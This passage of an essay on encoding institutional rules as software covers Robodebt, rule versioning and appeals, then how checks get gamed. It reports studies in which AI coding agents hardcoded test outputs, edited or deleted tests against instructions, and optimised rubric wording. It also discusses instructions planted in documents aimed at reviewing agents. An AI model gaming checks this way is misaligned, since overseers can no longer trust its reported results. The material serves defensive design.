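### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that people can have little protection even when the legal text prevails over the code. From 2015 to 2019 the government used automated checks to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. The law based a person's benefit on her income in each fortnight, but the tax office's data contained only a total from each employer, often for a whole year. The software spread that total evenly over the period and compared the averages with what the person had declared. If she didn't respond, or couldn't produce old payslips, the department could use the averages to calculate a debt.

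Here is an example with invented rates. The benefit is $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100, so for an income of y the payment is

f(y) = max(0, 500 − 0.5 × max(0, y − 100))

A student earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job and claims the benefit for the other 13. She is entitled to 13 × f(0) = $6,500. Her employer's report covers the full year, so the software assumes she earned $26,000 / 26 = $1,000 every fortnight. It calculates that she was entitled to only 13 × f(1,000) = $650, and the department demands $5,850 that she doesn't owe. Averaging is reliable when income is the same every fortnight, but the incomes of students, casual workers and people between jobs often vary.

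The government claimed about A$1.7 billion in such debts from more than 400,000 people. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the plan would need a change in the law, and that the government had gone ahead without one. The commission also heard from families of people who had taken their own lives after receiving demands. Its recommendations included creating a clear route for challenging automated decisions and giving independent experts access to the rules and algorithms behind them.

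Robodebt was computational governance, because software calculated the debts and the department pursued them with very little human review. The software also applied a different rule from the one in the Act. If the department had been obliged to publish an encoding linked to the legislation, a reviewer looking for the source of the division by 26 would have found none. One test case like the student's would have exposed the error before the scheme began. A check that could return "undetermined" would have done so whenever the fortnightly figures were missing. The department could still have used the annual total as a reason to ask the student for more information, but not as a reason to demand money from her.

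Publication alone probably wouldn't have stopped the scheme. The department's lawyers had already identified the legal problem. Journalists were explaining the averaging method to the public by early 2017, and the scheme ran for almost three more years. Some tribunal members ruled against averaging, but the department didn't appeal, so their unpublished decisions set no public precedent. The government gave up the method in November 2019, when it was about to concede a case in the Federal Court. The Act had been binding throughout, but the people with debts had nobody with the power to make the department follow it in every case, rather than only in the cases of those who appealed.

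### Revising an encoded rule

Each encoded rule should have a named owner who knows what it is for and can get it changed. A programmer can maintain the code, but someone in the office responsible for the rule has to decide whether a new version is right. That person also has to watch for amendments to the rule's text and rulings on what it means, since Diver warns that an encoding can fall behind both. The owner could give the encoding an expiry date, after which the software returns "undetermined" until someone confirms that the encoding is up to date.

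A new version may be necessary for several reasons, and these have different consequences for verdicts that the software has already given.

| Reason for the new version | Example | What happens to earlier verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| The committee amends the rule | From September 2027, students must pass each assessment as well as take it | They stand, because the old rule applied at the time |
| Someone finds an error in the encoding | "No more than 72 hours" should have been "less than 72" | The owner reopens every case that the error affected |
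| An appeal settles an unclear point | A panel rules that a trip counts as business if it includes a conference | The institution decides whether the ruling applies to older cases |

The record of every verdict therefore has to include the version of the encoding that produced it, as well as the version of the rule. The record described earlier for ASSESS-017 gives only the rule's version. If somebody corrected the encoding in March 2027, the rule would stay the same, and the university couldn't tell from that record which verdicts came from the faulty code.

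The links from the encoding to the source text also have to keep working when the text is amended. A report from Jersey's parliament, the States Assembly (2026), describes a drafting tool that automatically gives each paragraph of a law an identifier readable by both people and computers. The identifiers reflect the law's structure. If they change when a paragraph moves, an encoder would have to store the date of the text with the identifier.

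Before an amendment takes effect, the owner can run the old and new encodings on past cases and look at every verdict that changes. Suppose a university reruns last year's 1,000 modules against the amended assessment rule, and 60 change from pass to fail. In 55, students could qualify without passing one of the assessments, which is what the committee wanted to prevent. The other five rely on an outside body to examine an outcome, and the amendment accidentally dropped the exception for such modules. The committee can restore it before anyone redesigns a module. Past cases can't show how a rule will work in situations that haven't arisen, so the owner needs to test invented cases too.

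If the amendment still works badly, the university should be able to return to the previous version quickly. Hello, Governor!'s *Code as Contestable Law* (2021) argues that software makes rule changes look instantaneous, whereas people need time to adjust and to notice problems. It recommends ways of reversing a change, but Kybern, the website it describes, did not yet have any.

A review should also consider whether to repeal the rule. Chaudhri and colleagues observe that agencies get more blame for allowing something harmful than for forbidding something harmless, so they add rules more readily than they remove them. Automated checks could make this worse, because an office that adds a rule no longer has to find someone to check compliance with it.

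### Appealing to someone who can depart from the code

Whoever hears an appeal must have the authority to depart from the encoding. Otherwise the appeal can only show that the software evaluated its conditions correctly, which the lecturer in the flooded hospital example wouldn't dispute. They should also be independent of the rule's owner and the encoder, because either would be judging their own work.

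In September 2026 the lower house of Austria's parliament passed a bill that allows public authorities to make fully automated decisions, which must carry a label. Muna Duzdar, a member of one of the governing parties, told the house that anyone who objects within two weeks cancels the automated decision and gets a new one from a person, according to Parlamentskorrespondenz's *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026). This avoids an argument over whether the software was wrong. The government gives fee notices and general grants as examples of suitable decisions, but opponents complained that the bill sets no clear limits.

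A right like this protects only people who use it. Two weeks is a short time for someone who is ill or doesn't understand the letter, and many people who received Robodebt demands paid without appealing. If an objection reveals an error in the encoding, the institution should correct every affected case, whether or not the person objected.

People must also be able to know when there is something to contest. Most websites hide actions that the user isn't allowed to take. Kybern shows members every possible action and lets them propose any of them, including those they don't have permission to carry out. Similarly, a university's submission form could accept a module that failed a check and send it to the panel with the lecturer's explanation.

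An appeal can get stuck if nobody answers it. Chaudhri and colleagues suggest deadlines that, where the law allows, lead to approval, escalation or a compulsory review if an agency fails to act. Automatic approval would be reasonable for a travel exemption but dangerous for a change to a drug dose. An unanswered appeal about a dose should go to a more senior person.

Whoever decides the appeal should record the reasons, and the owner should read them. Some unusual cases need only an individual exception. But if the panel departs from the same rule for the same reason five times in a year, either the code or the text is wrong, and the owner should correct the code or ask the committee to amend the text.

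## How checkable rules can be gamed, corrupted or turned into surveillance

Appeals reveal errors that hurt somebody, but when a module wrongly passes a check, nobody has a reason to appeal. An AI agent can produce such passes quickly by querying a rule, revising the work, and querying again until the verdict changes.

### Passing a check without serving the rule

The nursing module on medicines failed ASSESS-017 because no assessment covered outcome 4, calculating doses. Suppose the lecturer asks an agent to fix the failure. Any of these changes would do it:

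| Change to the specification | New verdict | Effect on students |
|---|---|---|
| Add a dose calculation to the practical exam | Pass | They have to calculate doses in an exam |
| Add "4" to the outcomes that the essay covers | Pass | None |
| Delete outcome 4 | Pass, because the other three outcomes have assessments | None at first, though the teaching may later disappear too |

The second change takes one keystroke. The agent can make it without intending to deceive, since the lecturer asked it to remove a failure and it did. She sees a pass and may not check how the module passed.

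An agent can do the same with a whole set of professional standards. Suppose the software checks whether a module has a learning outcome that matches each of 30 standards. The agent rewrites the outcomes in the regulator's vocabulary, so that "understand common medicines" becomes "demonstrate safe and effective medicines management in partnership with patients". After a few rounds, every standard has a match, but the lectures, placements and exam haven't changed. Because the module passes, a panel that looks only at failed modules won't review it.

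People gamed rules long before they had agents. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it that familiar wording in a 1997 article about audit in British universities. Agents reduce the effort involved. A lecturer who rewrites 30 outcomes by hand spends hours reading the standards and may improve her teaching as a result, whereas an agent can rewrite them in minutes without her reading the standards at all.

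### What agents do when they work towards a test

Most of the evidence comes from programming, where automated tests serve as the check. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 large tasks, each with a written specification and visible tests. They then ran hidden tests that combined the same features without adding requirements, so a program that met the specification would pass both sets.

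The agents passed nearly all the visible tests and failed many of the hidden ones. One database program passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones, because the agent had built each feature separately and the features didn't work together. A module could fail in the same way if it assessed each outcome separately but never required students to combine the skills on a ward.

Deliberate exploits were rare, but in one case an agent that was supposed to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a machine can run, instead stored the expected outputs of the visible tests in a 2,900-line table. The table scored 97 percent on those tests and zero on the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that scored 53 percent on the visible tests and 43 percent on the hidden ones. The software managing the run chose the table because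 its visible score was higher. Keeping the draft with the best visible score can therefore select a fake even when nobody has asked for one.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered tests to contradict the specification and told agents to follow the specification, so agents could pass only by violating it. GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the tasks in one set based on real software projects, but only 2.9 percent in a set of shorter exercises. Letting agents resubmit after a failure, as a lecturer's agent would, raised the average rate of cheating from 33 to 38 percent on one set of impossible tasks, and raised honest success on the original tasks from 80 to 83 percent.

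Those models are now old, but newer ones still game checks. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave seven frontier agents machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts and classified 57.1 percent of the runs as gaming the score. The agents often submitted results that they had recognised as invalid. Because the shortcuts were planted, the 57.1 percent figure doesn't show how often a university's agents would game an ordinary check. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a security test attacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed mainly interested in how the test's scorer worked.

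Faulty checks may encourage gaming. In *EvilGenie* (2025), three commercial coding agents each wrote the expected answers directly into their programs on at most 2.1 percent of 145 clear problems. On the nine problems whose tests rejected some correct solutions, each agent did this on two to four (22 to 44 percent). The sample is small, but a lecturer whose good module keeps failing a badly encoded rule has an obvious reason to ask for whatever wording passes.

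### When the work is prose

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) report the closest measured parallel to the rewritten module. They trained a small language model to answer medical and scientific questions by rewarding answers that met a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. A second model decided which criteria each answer met.

A model was trained on medical questions with an accurate checker. Three of the strongest models available then compared its answers with those it gave before the training. They preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of the questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the earlier answers on 78.4 percent when they did not. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

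Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is an imbalance in their rubrics, where about 90 percent of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. A rubric writer can easily list what a good answer should include but can almost never list every way an answer can mislead or ramble. Institutional rules often have the same imbalance. ASSESS-017 checks whether an assessment exists for each outcome, but it has no condition that fails a module for claiming to assess five outcomes with one short essay.

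The parallel is limited because training changes the model itself over many rounds, while an agent revising a module might make a dozen attempts, and because the judges in the experiment were themselves models. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found something similar for sections of research papers. After a model was optimised for one set of criteria, its score on a second set fell from 10.4 to 7.0. A university that checks only the wording of its modules could likewise make them worse in ways it doesn't check.

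### Held-back checks and sampled review

One defence is to hide the checks. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, successful cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents also did worse on the honest tasks. Giving the agents read-only access to the tests restored their performance on the honest tasks, though other shortcuts remained.

Secrecy harms an institution more than it harms a programmer. Like the loan applicant with the secret credit score, a lecturer can't comply with a rule she hasn't seen, or argue that it is a bad one. New staff would suffer most, because experienced colleagues learn the hidden requirements from past rejections and pass them on to their friends.

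The hidden tests in *SpecBench* added no requirements, which suggests a better arrangement. A university can publish the whole rule and keep secret only what it will check. For example, it could announce that reviewers will pick one outcome from a module and ask for the exam question and some marked scripts. The lecturer would know everything she has to do, but her agent couldn't know which outcome to make look better than it is. If the module is sound, she has nothing extra to prepare. The choice has to vary, or people will soon work out which outcomes reviewers tend to pick.

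Adding more visible checks is a less reliable way to prevent gaming. When Zhao and colleagues let agents see tests that combined features, the gap between scores on visible and hidden tests fell from 35 to 9 points on the database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task. Stronger models generally had smaller gaps, so the problem may shrink as models improve.

Sampling can reveal gaming without catching most of it. Suppose 30 of a university's 1,000 modules have gamed a check, and reviewers read 50 modules at random. They have about a 79 percent chance (1 − 0.95³⁰) of reading at least one of the 30, but each gamed module has only a 5 percent chance of being read. Once the university knows the trick, it can search for other cases, for instance by listing every module that added an outcome to an essay without changing the essay question.

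The reviewers should look at exam papers and students' work rather than rely on the specification, which the agent has polished. They should also form a view before they see the software's result. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes an experiment in which an auditing agent with no access to the original judge flagged all six training runs that had exploited that judge. Six runs are too few to show how reliable such audits are.

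Agents also need an acceptable way to stop when a task is faulty. When Zhong and colleagues let them leave such a task and flag it for a person, GPT-5's cheating on one set of tasks fell from 54 to 9 percent, though the option made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1. A drafting agent could similarly report that outcome 4 has no assessment and that the lecturer has to decide whether to write one.

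Stricter instructions take less effort, but their effect varies widely. They cut GPT-5's cheating from 92 to 1 percent on one set of exercises, but only from 66 to 54 percent on a set of larger tasks. In *BAITBENCH*, prompts that stressed valid results reduced gaming by 6.2 percentage points.

### Unauthorised changes and planted instructions

Someone who can edit a rule doesn't need to game it. When agents treat a text as authoritative, one altered sentence can affect every decision they make afterward. By contrast, someone who slips a false paragraph into a printed handbook still has to fool each reader, some of whom will remember the old wording.

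Someone can also change the result of a check by altering the information it relies on. If somebody adds outcome 4 to the register of externally examined outcomes, the nursing module passes although ASSESS-017 hasn't changed. A false start date or a change to the list of which documents prevail over others would have a similar effect. An institution that protects only the wording of its rules leaves this more easily altered information unprotected.

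The agent under review may make the change itself. In *ImpossibleBench*, when Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated on one set of tasks, they mostly edited the tests, despite an explicit instruction not to. One agent in *EvilGenie* deleted the test file in 3.4 percent of the clear problems. Neither study involved an outside attacker; the agents had permission to write to the files used to judge their work.

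Access rights deal with much of this. An agent that drafts modules should be able to read the rules and the register but not change them. Agents that maintain documents, like the "garbage collection" agents in Rowe's harness, are harder to restrict because their job is to correct documents. Suppose a handbook gives students ten days to appeal and the regulations give them fifteen. An agent that changes the fifteen to ten would take away students' right to the extra five days while appearing only to tidy a document. Maintenance agents should therefore propose such corrections and leave the decision to the rule's owner.

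The institution also needs provenance, a record of who adopted each wording, when, and by what decision. Digital signatures can protect that record. The office responsible for a rule signs each version, and the software around the agent rejects any text that no longer matches its signature. The signature must cover the official wording, the encoded rule, its dates and the register.

Signing has some gaps that are easy to miss:

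- Last year's version still has a valid signature, so the software must also confirm that the version is in force.
- An agent that finds a rule through a search program reads a copy from an index. Somebody could alter that copy while the signed original stays intact, so the software has to compare the two.
- A signature proves that someone with the key approved the text, but not that the committee voted for it. The person who holds the key should therefore be someone other than the person who edits the text, and should check it against the minutes before signing.

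A document under review may also contain instructions planted for the agent, such as a sentence telling it to treat the module as approved. Because the language model receives both the rule and the module as text, it may wrongly treat that sentence as authoritative. The surrounding software can help by labeling signed texts as rules and everything else as material to examine, but the model may still ignore the labels.

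The safest course is to limit what a misled agent can do. A rule engine that receives only structured facts cannot follow an instruction written into a module's text, although the model extracting those facts might. If a policy engine enforces a payment limit, the limit holds even when the agent has accepted a false instruction. An institution can reserve heavier protections, such as multiple approvals for changes, for rules about money, safety and people's rights. If correcting a typo in a room-booking policy takes three approvals, staff will keep their own copies, and nobody will know which copies their agents are reading.

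### One error in every decision

An authentic rule can still contain a mistake, and encoding a rule changes how wrong decisions are distributed. Suppose, with invented figures, that a university's reviewers read 1,000 modules and have an independent 2 percent chance of deciding each one wrongly. They will make about 20 wrong decisions, and rarely fewer than 10 or more than 30. Now suppose one encoding decides all 1,000 modules, with a 2 percent chance that it contains an error that makes every decision wrong. The average is still 20 wrong decisions, but the university has a 98 percent chance of getting none and a 2 percent chance of getting 1,000.

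Whether that is worse depends on the harm. A university could probably cope with 1,000 late decisions about room bookings. If 1,000 modules lost a safety requirement at once, students couldn't avoid the gap by taking a different module, and there would be no colleague trained under a correct version to notice the omission.

Human reviewers aren't fully independent either, because they attend the same training, follow the same guidance notes and defer to the same chair. But their decisions differ enough that a lecturer whose module they reject can often point to a similar one they accepted, and the university then learns that the rule is unclear.

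Adding a second model as a checker doesn't necessarily restore that variety. Mahmoud and colleagues tested two main checkers, and the weaker one wrongly credited answers about seven times as often as the stronger one, yet both made almost the same mix of mistakes. They gave credit when an answer met only half of a two-part requirement, implied a point without stating it, or covered the right topic without making the precise claim the criterion demanded. This similarity is a reason not to count two models as two independent readers, though it doesn't prove that both failed on the same answers.

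A more dependable precaution is to introduce an encoding gradually. The university could apply a new one to 50 modules, have people independently decide the same modules using the source text, and extend it to the other 950 only after resolving any differences. An error that affects every module would almost certainly show up among the 50, but one that affects a single unusual module in each faculty might not, so the first group should include odd cases as well as typical ones.

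### Where the Flash Crash comparison fits

Rowe blames the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 on autonomous decisions made without enough structural constraints. He expects something similar to happen with AI agents in institutions, as the agents' small, defensible departures add up to what he calls compounding drift.

According to a joint report by the two American market regulators in September 2010, a large investor used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its selling pace by recent trading volume, without regard to price or time. Fast-trading firms bought contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which increased the volume, so the program sold faster. American prosecutors later blamed a London trader's deceptive orders as well, so the report's explanation is incomplete.

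The comparison fits where one agent's output becomes another's input. Suppose an agent drafting a module uses an approved module as its template. The template omits a practical exam for a good local reason, and the agent copies the omission without the reason. Another agent then uses the new module as the template for a third. After a few years, practical exams are unusual, although nobody decided to abolish them. The comparison also fits Rowe's concern about speed, because the market fell faster than people could work out what was happening.

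The market crash is a poor model of the shared error in an encoded rule, because the 1,000 modules in the earlier example don't influence one another. They are all wrong for the same reason, and would be just as wrong if the university checked one a week. An error in a rule can also take longer to notice. Traders could watch prices collapse, and most of the losses reversed the same afternoon, but a missing dose calculation may stay hidden until graduates are treating patients.

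The two problems also need partly opposite remedies. Shared, explicit rules reduce drift because every agent works from the same source, but they also let a single mistake affect more decisions. An institution that follows Rowe's advice will probably have fewer inconsistencies but a greater need to check its shared rules.

The selling program in the crash followed an explicit rule, but the rule's author had left price out of its conditions. The futures exchange's safeguard, another explicit rule, helped stop the fall by automatically pausing trading for five seconds, after which prices began to recover. A university could build a similar pause into its checks. If a rule that normally fails 3 percent of modules suddenly fails none, or 30 percent, the software could stop issuing verdicts under it until the rule's owner has reviewed it. That would catch some encoding errors, and perhaps a new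 way of gaming the rule, but it would miss an error that had been there since the first year.

### From helping the author to reporting on her

All these safeguards produce records that can be used against the people whose work they describe. For example, if a lecturer checks a rough draft to find her mistakes, her head of department could use the same result to count them.

Doug Belshaw, who advises organisations and is developing a tool called RACK, describes how checkable rules turn into surveillance among his clients. Somebody asks whether an AI tool could flag work that departs from the guidelines. A couple of meetings later the flag is compulsory, and soon there is a report on who didn't comply. He says it rarely begins with bad intentions. This is a consultant's observation, with no count of how often it happens, but it is plausible because each step is small and easy to justify.

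RACK lets a person or team write down how they work and turns this into instructions for their AI tools. It separates three kinds of instruction. A required instruction must come with a written reason, and nobody further down can override it. A default is a shared convention that whoever is closest to the work may adapt without permission. A personal instruction never leaves the person's computer. If a shared rule overrides a personal instruction, RACK notifies the person immediately. RACK doesn't log or transmit changes people make to defaults, and Belshaw has deliberately built no dashboard for managers.

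A university could divide its module rules in the same way. The rule that every outcome needs an assessment would be required, with the reason beside it. The order of headings in a specification would be a default, which a lecturer could change without appearing on anybody's list. The arrangement depends on administrators' restraint, since they could label every rule "required" and give vague reasons. An employer could also order staff to hand over their settings. RACK is still in development, so there is no evidence yet of how organisations use it.

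Keeping adaptations private can also hide bad defaults. If four in five lecturers drop a default, it is probably bad, and its owner would want to know. Staff could choose to report such problems anonymously, but an automatic count would find more cases.

Research on workplace monitoring gives some support to Belshaw's caution. In *The Transparency Paradox* (2012), Ethan Bernstein studied a mobile-phone factory in China where workers had found quicker methods but hid them whenever managers were watching. When the factory put curtains around some production lines, output on those lines rose by 10 to 15 percent. A later meta-analysis of 94 samples of workers, by Daniel Ravid and colleagues, found no evidence that electronic performance monitoring improved performance, and found that it was associated with more stress. Workers' attitudes were better when the monitoring was open and less invasive.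 Neither study concerned AI agents or rule checks, and putting a curtain around a production line is very different from keeping a draft private. But both studies give reason to doubt that a report on who failed will lead to better work.

Such a report would also name staff whose modules comply with every rule. With the invented error rates used earlier for 40 rules, about a third of fully compliant modules would get at least one false alarm. Once failures count against them, staff also have a stronger motive to let an agent adjust the wording until every check passes.

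The university needs to keep verdicts only on submitted work, because without them it can't reopen the cases that a faulty encoding affected. Verdicts on drafts can stay with the author, and the rule's owner can receive totals for each rule instead of for each person. A total such as "ASSESS-017 failed 140 drafts this term" may reveal a badly written rule. In a small department even a total can identify someone, so the software should withhold counts that cover only a few people.

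Private drafts make gaming harder to detect, because the institution can't see warning signs such as 40 queries in an hour followed by a pass. It can instead read a random sample of submitted modules with their exam papers, which gives a weaker warning but doesn't record how anyone drafted. Where the stakes are higher, as with controlled drugs or large payments, an institution may reasonably log every attempt. It should then tell staff about the log before they run their first check, and limit who can read it and for what purpose.
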